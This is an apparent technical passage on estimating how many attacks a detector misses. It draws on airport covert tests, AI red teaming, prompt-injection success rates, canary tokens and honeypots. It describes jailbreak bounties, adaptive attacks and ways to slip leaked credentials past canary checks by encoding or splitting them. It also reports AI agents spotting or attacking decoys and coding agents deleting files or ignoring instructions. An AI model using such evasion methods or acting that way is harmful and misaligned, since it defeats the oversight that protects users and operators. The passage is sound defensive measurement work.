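Airport security has used seeds on a large scale, in covert tests where someone tries to carry a weapon or an imitation through a checkpoint. In April and May 2015, inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hid inoperable handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies and went through checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the tests were designed. The result leaked to ABC News, and *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that TSA failed 67 of the 70 tests.

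Three catches in 70 tests is a recall of 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 12%, which is enough to show that the checkpoints were bad at catching these items. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* adds that the inspectors had no specialized training, so the result doesn't reflect unusual skill. But the inspectors tested only items hidden on the body, and recall for guns in hand luggage could have been quite different. A 2004 GAO report, also titled *Aviation Security*, had warned that results from TSA's own covert tests could not be generalized even to the airports where TSA ran them.

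Later results are much harder to interpret. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported a failure rate above half, and their source said that 80% was "in the ballpark". The official summary by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2017) mentions vulnerabilities in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but gives no rates. Without the number of tests, outsiders can't calculate an interval for the failure rate.

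The inspector general issued another report on covert tests in November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding as top secret and let only 13 people see it, none of them in TSA's leadership. Aviation security expert Jeffrey Price, interviewed in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), cautions against judging today's screening only by the older findings, because technology and procedures have changed.

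### False weapons on X-ray screens

Covert tests are too expensive to run thousands of times a day. Threat image projection (TIP) is cheaper. It uses software to add a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a weapon image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied four years of results from a European airport. The airport's threat image projection system inserted images of threats into 2.9% of bag images, which produced 1,199,838 trials with 728 screeners. The researchers also analyzed 1,184 of the airport's covert tests in which the item was in a bag, to check whether screeners who were good at spotting inserted images were also good at finding physical items.

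Screeners' hit rates on inserted images were moderately related to their performance in covert tests. When a screener's hit rate was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the item in a covert test were about 1.5 times as high. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study cited by Buser and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

Results on the inserted images predicted the ranking on covert tests better than the level of performance. Screeners found 79% of the covert test items, while their average hit rate on inserted images rose past 90% during the study. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on the images to find 90% of actual threats. An operator could use easily made seeds to track changes in detection and a few realistic ones to estimate the actual detection rate.

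Even the 79% depends on which tests the airport chose to run. For the baseline case, Buser and colleagues' statistical model predicts an 82% chance of detection on the simplest tests, 61% on harder ones and 35% on the hardest. Staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after each test, when they knew the outcome, so hindsight may have widened those gaps. Still, the difference between the simplest and hardest tests is far larger than the effect of a one-standard-deviation improvement in the screener's image score, which raises 82% to 87%.

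Changes to the image library can also change the hit rate, even when the screeners stay the same. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, since scores near the maximum no longer separate good screeners from average ones. GAO describes a similar practice at TSA. This makes sense for comparing and training staff, but if an operator keeps replacing easy seeds, the measured recall will depend partly on the replacements.

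Inserting threats may also improve the performance it measures. People miss rare targets more often, and one purpose of TIP is to make targets less rare. If the insertions do improve performance, the measured recall applies only while they continue.

### Red teams and bug bounties for AI systems

AI developers hire people to attack their systems, a practice called red teaming, or pay outsiders for successful attacks through bug bounties. Most published tests use separate environments instead of live traffic, but the same arithmetic applies.

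*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty program for classifiers that guard Anthropic's model Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received ten target questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would draw out detailed answers. A language model scored how much harmful information each answer contained. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

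Calculating recall requires a count of attacks, which hours of red-teaming don't provide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) comes closer by reporting the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-team queries, which lets readers compare versions of the system that received different amounts of testing. That rate isn't a miss rate, though, because one vulnerability may take hundreds of queries to find and could then work in many attacks.

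The denominator also depends on the classifier. To exclude people who used the program for other purposes, the paper counts queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%. It would not count queries from an attacker skilled enough to stay below that rate. If that attacker's discoveries still counted, the discovery rate would be too high.

Tests of prompt injection usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make an AI agent do what the attacker wants. This differs from a detector's miss rate because an attack can get past the detector and still fail if the agent doesn't follow the injected instructions. The table gives some recent figures.

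| System tested | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding tasks, no added safeguards | One attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03% |
| The same, with safeguards | One attempt by an adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Attacks hidden in content the agent reads | 2.94% to 3.77% |

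The Claude figures come from VentureBeat. The GPT-5.6 figures date from August 2026 and come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rows aren't comparable because each developer chose its own attacks and tasks. TechRepublic notes that the GPT-5.6 percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in production.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

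### Why seeds should be attacks that would have worked

A seed that the protected model would refuse anyway tests the detector on a case where it isn't needed. Karne's study of safety monitors shows how much this can distort the result. The study used 647 harmful requests, each worded three ways with the same intent. Karne gave each version to a language model eight times and counted that version as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests.

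With one wording of the 647 requests, the model answered only 12, and the monitor Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of all 647. With another wording, the model answered 340, and the monitor flagged 4% of those. An operator who drew seeds from the first set would report 94% recall for a monitor that misses nearly all the working attacks in the second.

The other three monitors that read only the request text did better on those 340 requests, catching 26%, 47% and 55%.

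To avoid this error, an operator can test each candidate seed on an isolated copy of the model with the detector off and record whether the attack works. The running example counts all attempts, so its operator would need to seed both working and failed attacks and calculate recall separately for each group.

Some attacks succeed only if they go unnoticed. Dziemian (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 AI models. Participants had to hijack the agents without alerting the user, and every model was vulnerable to at least some attacks.

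Operators shouldn't choose seeds because they beat the detector, since its recall on those seeds would be zero by construction. A successful bounty submission shows that a gap exists, but not how often real attackers use it.

### Attackers who adapt and try again

A seeded attack is a single attempt, while a real attacker can learn from a failure and try again. If the detector in the running example misses each attempt independently with probability 0.2, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through.

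Actual attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts in a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives them for one and 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. The last column of the table shows the success rate that the single-attempt rate would imply for multiple attempts if they were independent.

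| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Observed success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

Some targets probably fail after a few attempts, while others resist every attempt. A single-attempt success rate therefore greatly understates what a persistent attacker can achieve, and the formula that assumes attempts are independent overstates it. The operator has to directly measure the success rate over repeated attempts.

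Attackers who study a defense succeed even more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers introducing most of these defenses had reported near-zero attack success.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which an automated attacker revised based on the results. On one model, the success rate of the best attack against each defense averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of that gap may come from the choice of test cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that He and colleagues call vulnerable. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 points.

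Some defenses hold up against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked the model's responses before they reached the user, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

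The rule of three would put that filter's failure rate below 1 in 5,000, but it assumes 15,000 independent attacks. An attacker that builds each attempt on the last explores far fewer than 15,000 separate ideas. Willison (2026) makes the related point that an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 public attempts could still fail against a more sophisticated approach.

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to catch the attacker. With a recall of 0.8 and independent attempts, the detector flags an attacker four times on average before the first success. If the operator suspends an account after one flag, only one account in five gets an attack through. Suspension helps less against attackers who can easily open new accounts or practice on a copy of the detector. A useful seeding program would therefore include sequences of attempts and record whether the operator responded before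 one succeeded.

### Seeds that give themselves away

If reviewers can recognize a seed, its result can't be used to measure recall. TSA discovered this problem in its in-house covert tests, about 6,500 a year. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports. According to GAO, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

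TSA officials suspected that the tests hadn't stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't know. Some relied on new hires, National Guard members or employees of other government agencies. Zenko suggests that screeners may have recognized the testers by their appearance or behavior, and that some testers may have tipped off people they knew. The difference between the contractor's results and the local ones shrank after TSA pressed local managers to improve their tests.

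Inserted images can also be recognizable as fake. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to look unrealistic. Software can also detect such cues. The rule that spotted malicious CASCADE texts used only their opening characters.

One check is to mix seeds with real past attacks and see whether people or a simple classifier can tell them apart. If they do clearly better than chance, the detector may be able to as well. The check should cover each request's text, timing and account history. Passing it shows only that the seeds resemble attacks that somebody caught.

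Contractors and bounty participants can supply attacks that the defenders wouldn't have thought of, but real attackers may use attacks that neither group considered.

### Seeds that wear out

Even a good set of seeds loses value with use. At the European airport, each image library held about 1,000 images, with four views of every item, and the airport replaced at least 10% a year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images.

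AI developers often train on the attacks they find, which is good for security but spoils the measurement. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in a browser agent, then patching them. OpenAI later used GPT-Red, the attacker behind the GPT-5.6 figures above, to train its production models. The 0.05% failure rate therefore measures how GPT-5.6 Sol performs against an attacker similar to the one it trained with, and a different attacker might do better.

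When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, it had professional red-teamers attack the model in 129 web environments held out from training. As with audits, held-out seeds lose their value once engineers use the results to adjust the detector.

Training a monitor on missed attacks can improve its recall on new ones. Karne fine-tuned one monitor on requests in all three wordings, along with harmless text in matching styles, and recall on requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%. The improvement carried over to other benchmarks, and Karne measured it on requests that the monitor hadn't seen in training. An operator who trains on missed seeds likewise needs new seeds to measure recall again.

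## Canary tokens and other decoys

Seeds test the detector on attacks the operator chose, but a canary token can reveal real attacks that the detector missed. A canary token is a decoy, such as a fake password or customer record, that nobody has a legitimate reason to open or use. Doing so sets off an alert, whether or not the detector flagged the request that led there.

The procedure is simple:

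1. The operator creates a decoy that looks worth stealing, such as a login, a document, a database row or a line in an AI system's prompt.
2. The operator puts it where an attacker who got past the detector is likely to find it, and sets up an alert for any use of it.
3. An attacker tries the login or opens the document, which triggers the alert.
4. The operator traces the alert to a request and checks whether the detector flagged it.

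Tracing is easier if every decoy is unique. An article published by Symantec (2003) suggests planting a different fake login in each executive's email, so that the login an intruder tries shows whose email they read. A service could similarly put a different fake key in each customer's account.

The article calls these decoys honeytokens, after honeypots, which are whole decoy computers. It credits the term to Augusto Paes de Barros. *HoneyTokens* (Spitzner, 2003), a mailing list post, includes his message on the subject. The idea is much older than the term, since mapmakers were already adding invented streets to catch competitors who copied their maps. In the article's main example, a hospital creates a record for a nonexistent patient named John F. Kennedy, and any employee who opens it is probably snooping. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens, the online service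 Canarytokens later made them widely available.

### From alerts to missed attacks

Let c be the chance that a missed attack touches a canary. Then

missed attacks = canary alerts with no matching flag / c.

Suppose the operator in the running example gets 20 such alerts in a month and c is 0.10. The estimate is 200 missed attacks and a recall of 0.80, which matches the true values in the example. A random audit would take about a million reviews to find 20 missed attacks. With only 20 alerts, the 95% interval from chance alone is about 122 to 309 missed attacks, or a recall between 0.72 and 0.87.

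A wrong value of c can do more damage than chance. If c is really 0.05, the same 20 alerts mean 400 missed attacks.

| c | Missed attacks implied by 20 alerts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.44 |

Since c can't be more than 1, the detector missed at least 20 attacks, provided all 20 alerts are real. To work out how many more it missed, we need an estimate of c.

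A month with no alerts also limits how many attacks could have been missed, provided we know c, the chance that a missed attack touches a canary. The chance that M missed attacks all avoid the canaries is (1 − c)^M. If c is 0.10, this falls to 5% when M is about 28, so recall is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence. An audit of 10,000 requests that found no attacks could only show that recall was at least 0.21. But if c is 0.01, the limit rises to 298 missed attacks, and recall could be as low as 0.73.

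The recall figure and c have to cover the same attacks. The running example includes failed attempts, and an attack that fails early may never reach a canary. If half the missed attacks succeed and a fifth of those touch a canary, c is 0.10 for all missed attacks but 0.20 for successful ones. Dividing 20 alerts by 0.20 gives 100 successful attacks that the detector missed.

An operator who lets flagged requests continue can avoid estimating c by using the canary alerts as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate, if that method's assumptions hold.

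### Measuring c with exercises

The operator can measure c by having testers attack the system and counting how many of their attacks touch a canary. The testers should use attacks that the detector doesn't flag, or work with the detector switched off, because c describes attacks that got through. They also shouldn't know where the canaries are.

If 10 of 100 test attacks touch a canary, the 95% interval for c runs from about 0.055 to 0.174. Twenty alerts could then mean from 115 to 362 missed attacks, even before allowing for chance in the number of alerts. Measuring a c of 0.10 to within a fifth of its value would take about 860 test attacks.

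The test attacks also need the same mix of familiar and novel attacks as the missed attacks. Of the 200 missed attacks in the running example, 38 are familiar and 162 are novel. Suppose 30% of the familiar ones touch a canary but only 5% of the novel ones do, perhaps because the novel method leads to a different part of the system. The operator would get about 20 alerts. If the testers used only familiar attacks, they would measure c as 0.30, and the operator would estimate 67 missed attacks and a recall of 0.92.

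For stolen passwords, the designer can largely set c in advance. Websites normally store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that a thief has to crack by guessing. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing several false passwords, called honeywords, alongside the real one for each account. A thief who cracks the file can't tell which password is real. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which one is real and raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with a honeyword.

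With 19 honeywords per account, a thief who picks one of the 20 passwords at random has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The chance is lower if the real password looks more like something a person would choose, or if the thief has seen it in a leak from another site. For most other decoys, c depends on where attackers go and what tempts them.

### How people behave around decoys

In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues proposed a system for planting documents that would expose employees trying to steal information. In later experiments, people posed as intruders on someone else's computer. Decoy files exposed more than 40% of them in the first minute and all of them within ten minutes.

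*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes results from the Tularosa study, in which 123 professional red teamers each spent a day attacking a simulated network. The network had 50 real machines, and for about half the participants it also had 50 decoys. Some participants in each group read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

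All 60 participants who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. The rule of three gives a lower bound of 95% on c for similar attackers on that network. But half the machines were decoys, and a single packet sent to one triggered an alert, so a routine scan would set one off. On a real network, harmless scans might also trigger alerts.

Attempts to log in to a decoy are stronger evidence of an attack, but they were less common. Each group with decoys had roughly 30 participants, and 22 in the unwarned group tried to log in to one, compared with 11 in the warned group. Measured this way, c was about 0.73 without the warning and 0.37 with it. An operator who measured c on unwarned testers and then faced warned attackers would underestimate the number of missed attacks by half.

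Ferguson-Walter and colleagues don't think the warned participants were avoiding decoys. That group set off its first alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 for unwarned participants, and triggered more alerts in total. They seem to have gone looking for the deception and made less progress with their attacks. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for decoys. He reported, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

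Real intruders may be more careful than the participants, who faced no consequences if caught and had one day for work that more than half of them said usually takes a week or longer.

### AI attackers and the placement of decoys

Comparing decoys takes less work with a questionnaire. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) showed 47 people file listings, web traffic and similar data, some of it containing decoys. The participants marked the lines they would attack and the ones they thought were traps.

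Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai later gave the same questions to 21 AI models. The company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports that the models marked decoys for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Rates for individual models ranged from 61% to 92%. Models still attacked a trap 73% of the time after identifying it as one in their reasoning.

These percentages aren't estimates of c in live use. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. A model could also mark any number of lines as worth attacking without penalty, so it had little reason to leave out a doubtful one.

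The position of the decoy made a large difference in live tests. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) told small AI models to extract records from a mock service. In the first experiment, the service had a debugging page that deliberately exposed a real key, and the decoys were elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent found the real key, took the records in six calls and never touched a decoy.

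Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a canary key. This time the agent used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the first was very small, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

The operator still should not take 0.95 as the value of c. None of the agents in those 20 sessions extracted the records, because the canary had replaced the only real key available. A successful attacker has found a working route, like the agent in the first experiment, and may have no reason to try a decoy. The operator should therefore measure c on test attacks that succeed, and put canaries along several routes to the things worth stealing.

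Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, ran a larger test in a mock cloud environment. Its report, *AI Agents vs. Canaries* (2026), covers 951 attack runs by ten AI models, with about ten runs for each model in each scenario. According to the report, in 95.9% of the runs that compromised the environment, a canary raised an alert before the attack succeeded.

This is much closer to c, because it covers only successful attacks. But it applies to canaries the vendor placed in its own test environment. An operator who borrowed the figure would conclude that 20 alerts meant 21 missed attacks. If c were 0.10 on the operator's system, that estimate would be too low by a factor of almost ten.

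Tracebit also found that warning the models about possible deception sharply reduced how often they fully compromised the environment. hrbrmstr notes that this conflicts with the questionnaire results, in which models attacked traps they had already recognized. The lower success rate doesn't show whether c changed, because the operator would also need to know how many of the warned attackers that still succeeded had touched a canary.

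Attackers can also learn to recognize decoys. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots, describes Honeypot Hunter, a tool spammers were using by 2004. The spammers wanted to route their traffic through other people's computers, so the tool tested each computer by instructing it to connect back to the spammer's machine. If the computer reported success but no connection arrived, it was a decoy.

AI attackers can automate such checks. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI attack tool that identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included clues for spotting them, and 19% when it didn't. If c fell as the tool's failure rate did, from 0.81 to 0.03, an operator who kept using the old figure would underestimate the number of missed attacks by a factor of 27. A drop in canary alerts could mean that the detector has improved or that attackers have learned what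 to avoid.

### Canaries in prompts

A developer can also put a canary in an AI model's system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model. The canary is a unique string or a fake credential, and the developer checks the model's responses for it. If it appears, someone has probably got the model to reveal its instructions. A fake credential can also raise an alert if someone tries to use it.

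*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents that need real credentials. The real credentials are in a separate store that the agent's tools can read, and the canary credentials are in the text that the model sees. This keeps the canaries from interfering with legitimate tool calls.

An attacker who knows about the canaries might ask the model to encode the credentials, paraphrase them or reveal them a few characters at a time. A search for the exact string would miss all of these, so c may be close to 1 for a plain copy and 0 for the rest. Test leaks should therefore include encoded and partial ones. The paper considers attacks of this kind, but not credentials that leave through the structured arguments of a tool call.

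Benchmark creators put a unique "canary string" in their files so that AI developers can filter those files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the files, but this doesn't help to estimate how many attacks a detector missed.

### Honeypots that count AI attackers

Some honeypots are designed to measure how many attackers are AI agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put decoy servers on the internet and hid instructions in the text that visitors saw after connecting. An AI agent might follow the instructions, while an ordinary attack program would ignore them. Response times helped rule out people, because the AI agents in their own tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

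In about three months, Palisade Research's honeypot servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and flagged eight potential AI agents. At least one was probably a person, because the pauses between commands often exceeded ten seconds. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which had also passed the timing test.

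This count leaves out AI agents that ignore the hidden instructions, because they look like ordinary attack programs. If half of all AI agents followed the instructions, the true number would be about twice the count. Developers also train newer models to resist hidden instructions, so the count could stay flat while the number of AI attackers grows.

Pasquini and colleagues avoid relying on hidden instructions. In one of their designs, visitors to a fake service must write a short record of the change they want before it releases any credentials. This text, together with any model name the agent gives, identified which of 15 candidate models was behind an attack about 90% of the time. But a honeypot only records the attackers that visit it, and neither design shows how many attacks got past a detector elsewhere.

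### False alerts and attacks that touch nothing

Legitimate users sometimes touch canaries by accident. The Symantec article describes a confused employee opening the wrong file, and backup software that reads every file could also touch one. In the running example, if one harmless request in a million touched a canary, the operator would get about ten false alerts a month. Counting these with the 20 real alerts would raise the estimate to 300 missed attacks and lower estimated recall to 0.73. Reviewers can easily read 30 alerts, but they may not be able to tell what each user intended.

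AI agents make this harder, because a legitimate agent may use any credential it finds. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent with a valid key in its instructions visited the debugging page, used the canary key it found there and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute suspension.

Repeated alerts from one attacker can also inflate the count. In a test with several AI agents, some kept trying the same canary key minutes after the system had blocked them. The operator should count each attack once, however many alerts it triggers.

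Many attacks never touch a decoy. Someone who persuades an AI model to write instructions for making a weapon doesn't need to steal a password or open a file. For attacks like this, c is zero, so even thousands of them would produce no alerts.

Suppose 100 of the 200 missed attacks in the running example are requests for harmful text, and a fifth of the other 100 touch a canary. The operator gets 20 alerts and correctly measures c as 0.20 from test break-ins. The operator then estimates 100 missed attacks and a recall of 0.89, because the estimate leaves out the requests for harmful text.

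The operator can avoid this error by calculating recall only for attacks that could reach a canary, which means excluding harmful-text requests from the caught attacks too. If 500 of the 800 caught attacks were requests for harmful text, recall on the rest is 300 / (300 + 100), or 0.75. The operator needs another method to estimate recall on harmful-text requests.

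## Working back from harm, complaints and old logs

Canaries reveal only attacks that touch a decoy. Other missed attacks are discovered because they do damage, such as when a customer finds files missing or another company traces an intrusion back to the service. Staff may also find an attack months later while searching old logs. Banks rely heavily on complaints, because cardholders dispute payments they didn't make.

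The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect evidence of attacks from damage, complaints, outside notices and later log searches.
2. Confirm that each report describes a real attack, and trace it to the request that caused it.
3. Check whether the detector flagged that request at the time. A flag that somebody added because of the report doesn't count, and neither does the verdict of a newer version of the detector.
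4. Merge reports about the same attack.
5. Divide the number of unflagged attacks by the reporting probability, r, which is the chance that a missed attack leads to a report the operator can trace.

As a formula,

missed attacks = reported attacks with no flag / r.

Suppose the operator in the running example receives six such reports about one month's traffic, and r is 3%. The operator estimates 6 / 0.03 = 200 missed attacks and a recall of 0.80, both of which are correct. The formula is the same as for canary alerts, but the operator has much less control over what victims notice than over where to put a decoy.

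| Reporting probability | Missed attacks implied by six reports | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 300 | 0.73 |
| 3% | 200 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 120 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 60 | 0.93 |

An operator who knows only that r is between 1% and 10% can only place recall between 0.57 and 0.93. Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if r is exactly 3%, six reports are consistent with anywhere from 73 to 435 missed attacks, or a recall between 0.65 and 0.92.

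A month with no reports is reassuring only if victims usually report. If the reporting rate r is 3%, the 95% upper limit is about 98 missed attacks, so recall is at least 0.89. If r is 0.1%, the limit is about 3,000, no better than the limit from auditing 10,000 random requests and finding no missed attacks.

### Estimating the reporting probability

A missed attack produces a usable report only if it does damage, the victim notices, the victim tells the right company, and staff trace the report to a request. If the chances of these four steps are 50%, 30%, 40% and 50%, r is 3%. Errors in the four estimates multiply, so an operator who overestimates each one by a third would get 3% when the true figure is about 1%.

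Attacks that the detector flagged but didn't stop provide a better estimate of r. If victims reported 24 of the 800 flagged attacks, r is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 2.0% to 4.4%. Using this estimate is equivalent to using the capture-recapture overlap formula with victims as the second channel, so it assumes that victims are equally likely to report attacks the detector caught and attacks it missed. The method doesn't work if the operator warns the victims or blocks flagged attacks, because blocked attacks do no damage.

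Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. Suppose 50 of the 200 missed attacks destroy data, and victims report one in ten of these. The other 150 copy data, and victims report one in 150. The operator receives six reports, five of destroyed data and one of copied data. If the operator measured r only on destructive attacks, it would get 10% and estimate 60 missed attacks and a recall of 0.93.

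An operator can look for signs of harm without waiting for formal complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user became more upset. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behavior. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user said all the data was gone.

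Working back from harm is a good way to discover kinds of failure that nobody was looking for, but it doesn't count them well. If a tenth of conversations go badly and violations are twice as common in those as in the rest, the conversations that go badly contain only about 18% of all violations. The person harmed may also not be in the conversation. Sheahan describes a user who asked for help with a message requesting a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge looked at the conversation only because the user's own messages sounded distressed.

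### Why recent months look clean

Reports take time to arrive, so the most recent months always look better than they were. Insurers face the same problem when an accident has happened but the policyholder hasn't yet filed a claim. They call these losses "incurred but not reported" and estimate them from how long past claims took to arrive.

Suppose a typical month's attacks lead to six reports, of which one arrives the same month, two arrive one month later, two arrive two months later and one arrives three months later. The table shows what the operator would see at the end of June if the detector and the attacks hadn't changed all year.

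| Month of attack | Reports so far | Share usually in by now | Corrected reports | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 100% | 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| April | 5 | 83% | 6 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| May | 3 | 50% | 6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| June | 1 | 17% | 6 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Without the correction, the detector seems to have improved from 0.80 to 0.96 in three months.

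Insurers' usual method, the chain ladder, builds the correction from older months. In those months, the total grew from one report to three by the end of the following month, then to five, then to six, so the growth factors are 3, 5/3 and 6/5. The operator multiplies June's single report by all three factors (6 in total), May's three reports by the last two (2 in total) and April's five by the last one (1.2).

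The correction is unreliable for the latest month because it multiplies so few reports. If the expected number of reports by the end of June is one, there is a 37% chance of getting none, which would give an estimated recall of 1, and an 18% chance of getting two, which would give 0.67.

An alternative, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, takes the reports that have already arrived and adds the number of late reports the operator would normally expect. For June that number is five. If none, one or two reports have arrived, the corrected total is five, six or seven, and estimated recall is 0.83, 0.80 or 0.77. The estimate is steadier because it assumes that June resembled earlier months, but this assumption also makes it slow to show a change. If missed attacks had tripled to 600, about three reports would have arrived by the end of June. The method would then estimate 267 missed attacks and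 a recall of 0.75, when the true recall was 0.57.

Both methods account only for reports still to come, while r accounts for attacks that nobody will ever report. Both methods also assume that reports keep arriving at the usual pace, which a sudden search through old logs would disrupt.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Investigators of network intrusions measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a system before anyone detects the intrusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, based on cases the security firm investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got inside companies. A company looking back over its last three months would therefore not yet know about most of the espionage intrusions from that period that it will eventually discover.

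In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim organization was the first to detect the intrusion. Outside parties notified the victim in another 34%, and the attackers themselves did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to notify the victim 44% of the time, since they have to make contact to collect a ransom.

The 52% isn't a recall figure, because the data leaves out intrusions that nobody has discovered. That omission makes organizations look better at detection than they are. But a company that quickly catches an intruder may never hire Mandiant, and leaving out those cases makes organizations look worse. The figures don't show which effect is larger.

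Median dwell time has a similar problem, because it covers only intrusions that somebody found. If investigators get better at finding old intrusions, the median goes up. Mandiant attributes much of the latest rise to the number of long-running espionage and North Korean cases it handled, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean detection got worse.

An attack is also harder to trace to the request that caused it when the intruder goes unnoticed for a long time. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, points out that the victims then can't see how the intruder got in. They also can't check whether their detector flagged the first step, so they have to leave the attack out of the recall estimate even though they know it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends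 that AI developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about agents' tools for later investigators.

Logs can have gaps even within the retention period. In November 2025, a mistake during a software migration caused OpenAI's developer platform to drop some audit log events. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring of those logs, and there was no alarm for a drop in their volume. OpenAI learned of the gap from a customer in February 2026. Anyone who searched the logs for a dropped event could have wrongly concluded that it never happened.

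### When a monitor agrees with the staff

In March 2026, OpenAI described an AI monitor that read more than 99.9% of its employees' coding agent traffic, including the agents' reasoning. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees escalated on their own, as well as some that nobody had reported. OpenAI said it could not yet measure false negatives with confidence.

That caution was justified, because agreement with the staff is weak evidence about the incidents they didn't notice. Suppose employees had escalated 20 incidents and the monitor had flagged all 20. We could then be 95% confident that its recall on incidents of that kind was at least 86%. But employees tend to notice agents that delete files or openly ignore an instruction, and those are also easy for a monitor to spot in a transcript.

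If employees notice one incident in ten, and the monitor catches all of those but only half of the others, the monitor's recall is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It would still catch every escalated incident. A harder test would use incidents that people discovered without reading the transcript, such as those an outside company complained about.

### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion

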